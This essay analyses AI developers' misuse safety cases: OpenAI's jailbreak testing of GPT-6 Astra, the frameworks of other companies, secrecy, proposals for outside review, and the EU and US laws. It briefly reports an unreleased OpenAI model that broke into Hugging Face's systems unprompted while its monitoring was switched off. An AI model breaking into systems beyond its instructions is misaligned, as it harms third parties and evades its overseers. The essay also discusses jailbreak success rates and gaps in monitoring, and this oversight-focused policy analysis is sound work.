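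GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the hardest test of this approach so far because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with the model, and concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

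That is a big improvement, but the remaining 8.5% is too high for the safety case to rely mainly on the model's own refusals. Someone who picked attacks from that test set at random would need about 12 attempts on average to get one past the model. The safety of the release therefore depends on the classifiers and monitoring stopping most of what the model lets through.

The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of defence, though they are well designed for that purpose. Half of the fixed prompts came from an automated attacker whose output was kept out of the training data, which shows whether the model learned something general or only how to recognise familiar attacks. Another test used attackers that adapt over several turns. For a budget of $n$ attempts, OpenAI counted the model as successful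 only if it withstood all $n$, which is much closer to an attacker's point of view than an average is.

Testing a model without its classifiers is a defensible, cautious choice if the model passes on its own, since adding a layer should only make attacks harder. If the model doesn't pass, the safety case must include an estimate of how many of the model's misses the classifiers catch, and tests of the model alone can't measure this.

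OpenAI was already changing its safety rules when it released Astra. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The reasons were Astra's cyber capability and a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

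Nobody had told the model to do this, so it wasn't a case of misuse, but the reason nobody caught it in time also matters for misuse. OpenAI had not switched on monitoring for that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Under every framework of this type, developers turn on safeguards when a model reaches some level of capability. If a developer underestimates a model, even an excellent classifier may not be running. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% more computation.

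There is also some doubt about who inside OpenAI does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't settle the question, but a safety case can't rely on a named group to reassess risk after each jailbreak if that group no longer exists.

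### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Among AI companies' frameworks, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes the most direct use of safety cases. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse needs a safety case before general release, and a governance body within the company has to judge the case adequate. The case has to cover how well the safeguards hold up and how likely and serious misuse would be. The sketch by Shah and colleagues shows what such a case might contain. The framework doesn't require the company to publish the finished case, and the company's model cards give the public a summary.

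| | Anthropic, 2025 report | OpenAI, for GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | Anthropic can't rule out significant help with weapons for people with basic training | High or Critical capability | A critical capability level |
| Standard | "Robust to persistent attempts to misuse" | Risk of severe harm sufficiently minimised | A safety case that the company judges adequate |
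| Public evidence | Red-team hours, block rates, repair times | Includes jailbreak tests of the model without classifiers | Summaries in model cards |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A corporate governance body |
| Main claim | Universal jailbreaks are hard to find and quickly repaired | Residual harm is acceptable, with no figure given | Depends on the individual safety case |

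xAI took a very different approach in its risk management framework of August 2025, which accepts a system if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This standard has the advantage of being a number, so anyone with the test set could check it. But it is an average over requests that xAI chooses, so a model could meet it and still have universal jailbreaks like those that FAR.AI later found for Grok 4.5.

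Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta stops developing a model if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios. If the model would help significantly without being enough by itself, Meta doesn't release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. The claim that safeguards have done this is a claim about harm, and it is hard to support for a model with public weights because anyone who downloads the model can run it without a classifier.

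### Do these documents amount to safety cases?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, judged in 2025 that the companies' published reports were not safety cases. That still seems true of most of what developers publish, although the documents fall short in different ways.

Anthropic's 2025 report does fairly well against the four parts of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe. It has an argument, evidence for several steps and a clear scope, including a list of threats that get less protection. Its objective is weak, because "significant obstacles" could describe almost any serious effort. The claim that it covers the main routes to harm relies on work that readers can't see.

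OpenAI's public case for Astra has a clearer objective, to keep severe harm sufficiently unlikely, and good evidence about one layer of safeguards. The argument connecting that evidence to the objective is the hardest part to find. OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of test attacks and concludes that the residual risk is acceptable, but that conclusion also depends on how many people will attack, what the classifiers catch and how quickly OpenAI would notice a failure.

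OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached that standard. OpenAI says that each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines are for training runs, but this explanation also applies to misuse classifiers. OpenAI also thinks developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

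The public sees only part of what developers write. A safety case doesn't have to be public, and in other industries the main reader is often a regulator. Anthropic's unredacted report and OpenAI's Safeguards Reports may contain much better arguments than the public versions. But if nobody outside the company has read a safety case, no outsider can challenge it, and the company that accepts the residual risk also profits from the release.

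Outside reviewers can assess confidential material. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, with access to material that the public version left out. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. That report concerned models acting on their own, but a similar review for misuse classifiers could examine the threat models that Anthropic keeps internal.

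OpenAI's framework does not guarantee such a review. Under it, OpenAI "may" ask independent evaluators to stress-test safeguards when a model approaches a new risk tier, and considers outside advice where available and appropriate. A developer under pressure to release a model could comply with that wording without consulting anyone outside the company.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Anthropic said it made redactions to protect proprietary information and keep useful details from attackers, and because some of the analysis was still preliminary. It added that describing its main threat models might encourage people to attempt them. This is a good reason to withhold a list of the most promising routes to a biological weapon, even though critics would most like to examine that list.

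The company has a much weaker reason to withhold the number of hours that red-teamers spent on the deployed classifier, or the level of risk at which it would restrict access, because neither would help anyone make a weapon. The breakdown of the 30 prompts that got through is an intermediate case, since a developer could say how many techniques were involved without naming them.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly found that the methods and results of tests for dangerous capabilities were often very opaque. Epoch AI doubted that the need to keep dangerous information secret fully explains this. The public benchmarks are easier to inspect, but most have become too easy for current models.

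Differences between companies also suggest that caution isn't the only reason reports leave out details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included some useful details the others lacked. If one company can safely publish a detail about its testing, its competitors need a specific reason for leaving out the equivalent.

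The comparison used *STREAM*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers what developers should disclose about chemical and biological capability tests, including how the results affected their decisions, but it doesn't cover safeguards. A version for classifiers would be harder to write, because a capability test has a fixed set of questions while an attack on a classifier can take any form. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025), the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend a best combination of safeguards because researchers were still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

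### What would let outsiders check

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, made seven recommendations in 2026 that would fill part of this gap for biology:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false-positive rates on harmless requests.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
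3. Judge whether safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how requirements tighten as a model gives more biological uplift, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how new findings lead to a fresh assessment.
6. Give vetted researchers access as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever those researchers get looser restrictions.

The recommendation about false positives matters because a classifier that blocks everything would score 100% on any list of harmful requests. Anthropic published its 99.7% result without a false-positive rate for the same classifier, so a reader can't tell how much of it came from recognising harm and how much from blocking biology in general.

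The second recommendation would supply evidence for two inputs to an uplift model, the delay that safeguards add and how much the AI model helps someone who gets past them. If every developer measured both in the same way, outsiders could at least compare the results, even if nobody agreed on how many attackers there are.

The fourth recommendation addresses a problem with tiers. A model that barely reaches OpenAI's High level faces the same written standard as one just short of Critical, although the second may be far more dangerous. A safety case that explicitly estimates harm accounts for this automatically, because greater uplift raises the estimate and stronger safeguards are then needed to offset it. Frameworks that rely on tiers need a separate rule requiring stronger safeguards for the more dangerous models within a tier.

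GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly examine safeguards in the model itself and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a way to evaluate all the safeguards and combine the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker. Tying each level to a kind of attacker is a good idea. Combining the results into one level is riskier because safeguards can fail together, so a level should probably be based on testing attacks against the whole system.

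Outside groups have started to build the tests. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, presents one for biology. SecureBio stresses how much useful and dangerous biology overlap, so a good test has to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

Governments are also paying for tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI that includes GovAI. It already had a contract with CAISI in the United States. These contracts give regulators expertise that few have in-house. They also mean the same small group of organisations proposes standards, builds tests and advises governments, so a blind spot they share could affect the standards, the tests and the advice.

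OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that can test models before release and help with independent assessments. What these tests can show depends largely on what the testers receive. If they get only the finished model, they can look for jailbreaks, but failing to find any doesn't show that none exist. If they also get the developer's threat models, monitoring records and written justification, they can check whether the safety argument would still hold if someone found a jailbreak. If they publish what they tried and for how long, the public won't have to rely on the developer's summary, as it had to for CAISI's verdict on Fable 5.

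### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

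Under that chapter, a developer defines risk tiers in advance and decides whether each systemic risk is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. The margin must take into account that people may get around the safeguards. The safeguards must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and the developer must test how well they work. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

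The developer then sends the AI Office a report with a detailed justification for that finding and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This is effectively a residual-risk argument, though it isn't called one, and the passage on written justifications in OpenAI's framework closely resembles it. However, the developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the public gets at most a summary.

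OpenAI's rules for updating its safety argument suit arguments about capabilities better than arguments about classifiers. OpenAI commits to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, and to consider an update every six months regardless. At the six-month review, it treats an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. But a published jailbreak can defeat a classifier's safety case without any change in the model. Updates to such a case therefore depend almost entirely on the first commitment, which applies only if OpenAI notices that the justification has been undermined.

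California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, review whether those safeguards are adequate before release, and use third parties to assess them. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. They may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions.

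The act mainly requires a developer to follow its own published framework and forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't set a level of protection or require a developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. But OpenAI uses a single document for California and the EU, so its promise to write down why residual risk is acceptable is part of the framework it must follow under Californian law. The drawback is that a company is legally safer if it promises little, because a commitment such as "sufficiently minimise" is much harder to break than "no more than one day in ten".

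The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer challenged under that rule would have had to argue, as a safety case does, that the risk remaining with its safeguards in place was acceptable. When the governor signed the bill in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires faster reporting of safety incidents than California does, but it does not require developers to justify the remaining risk.
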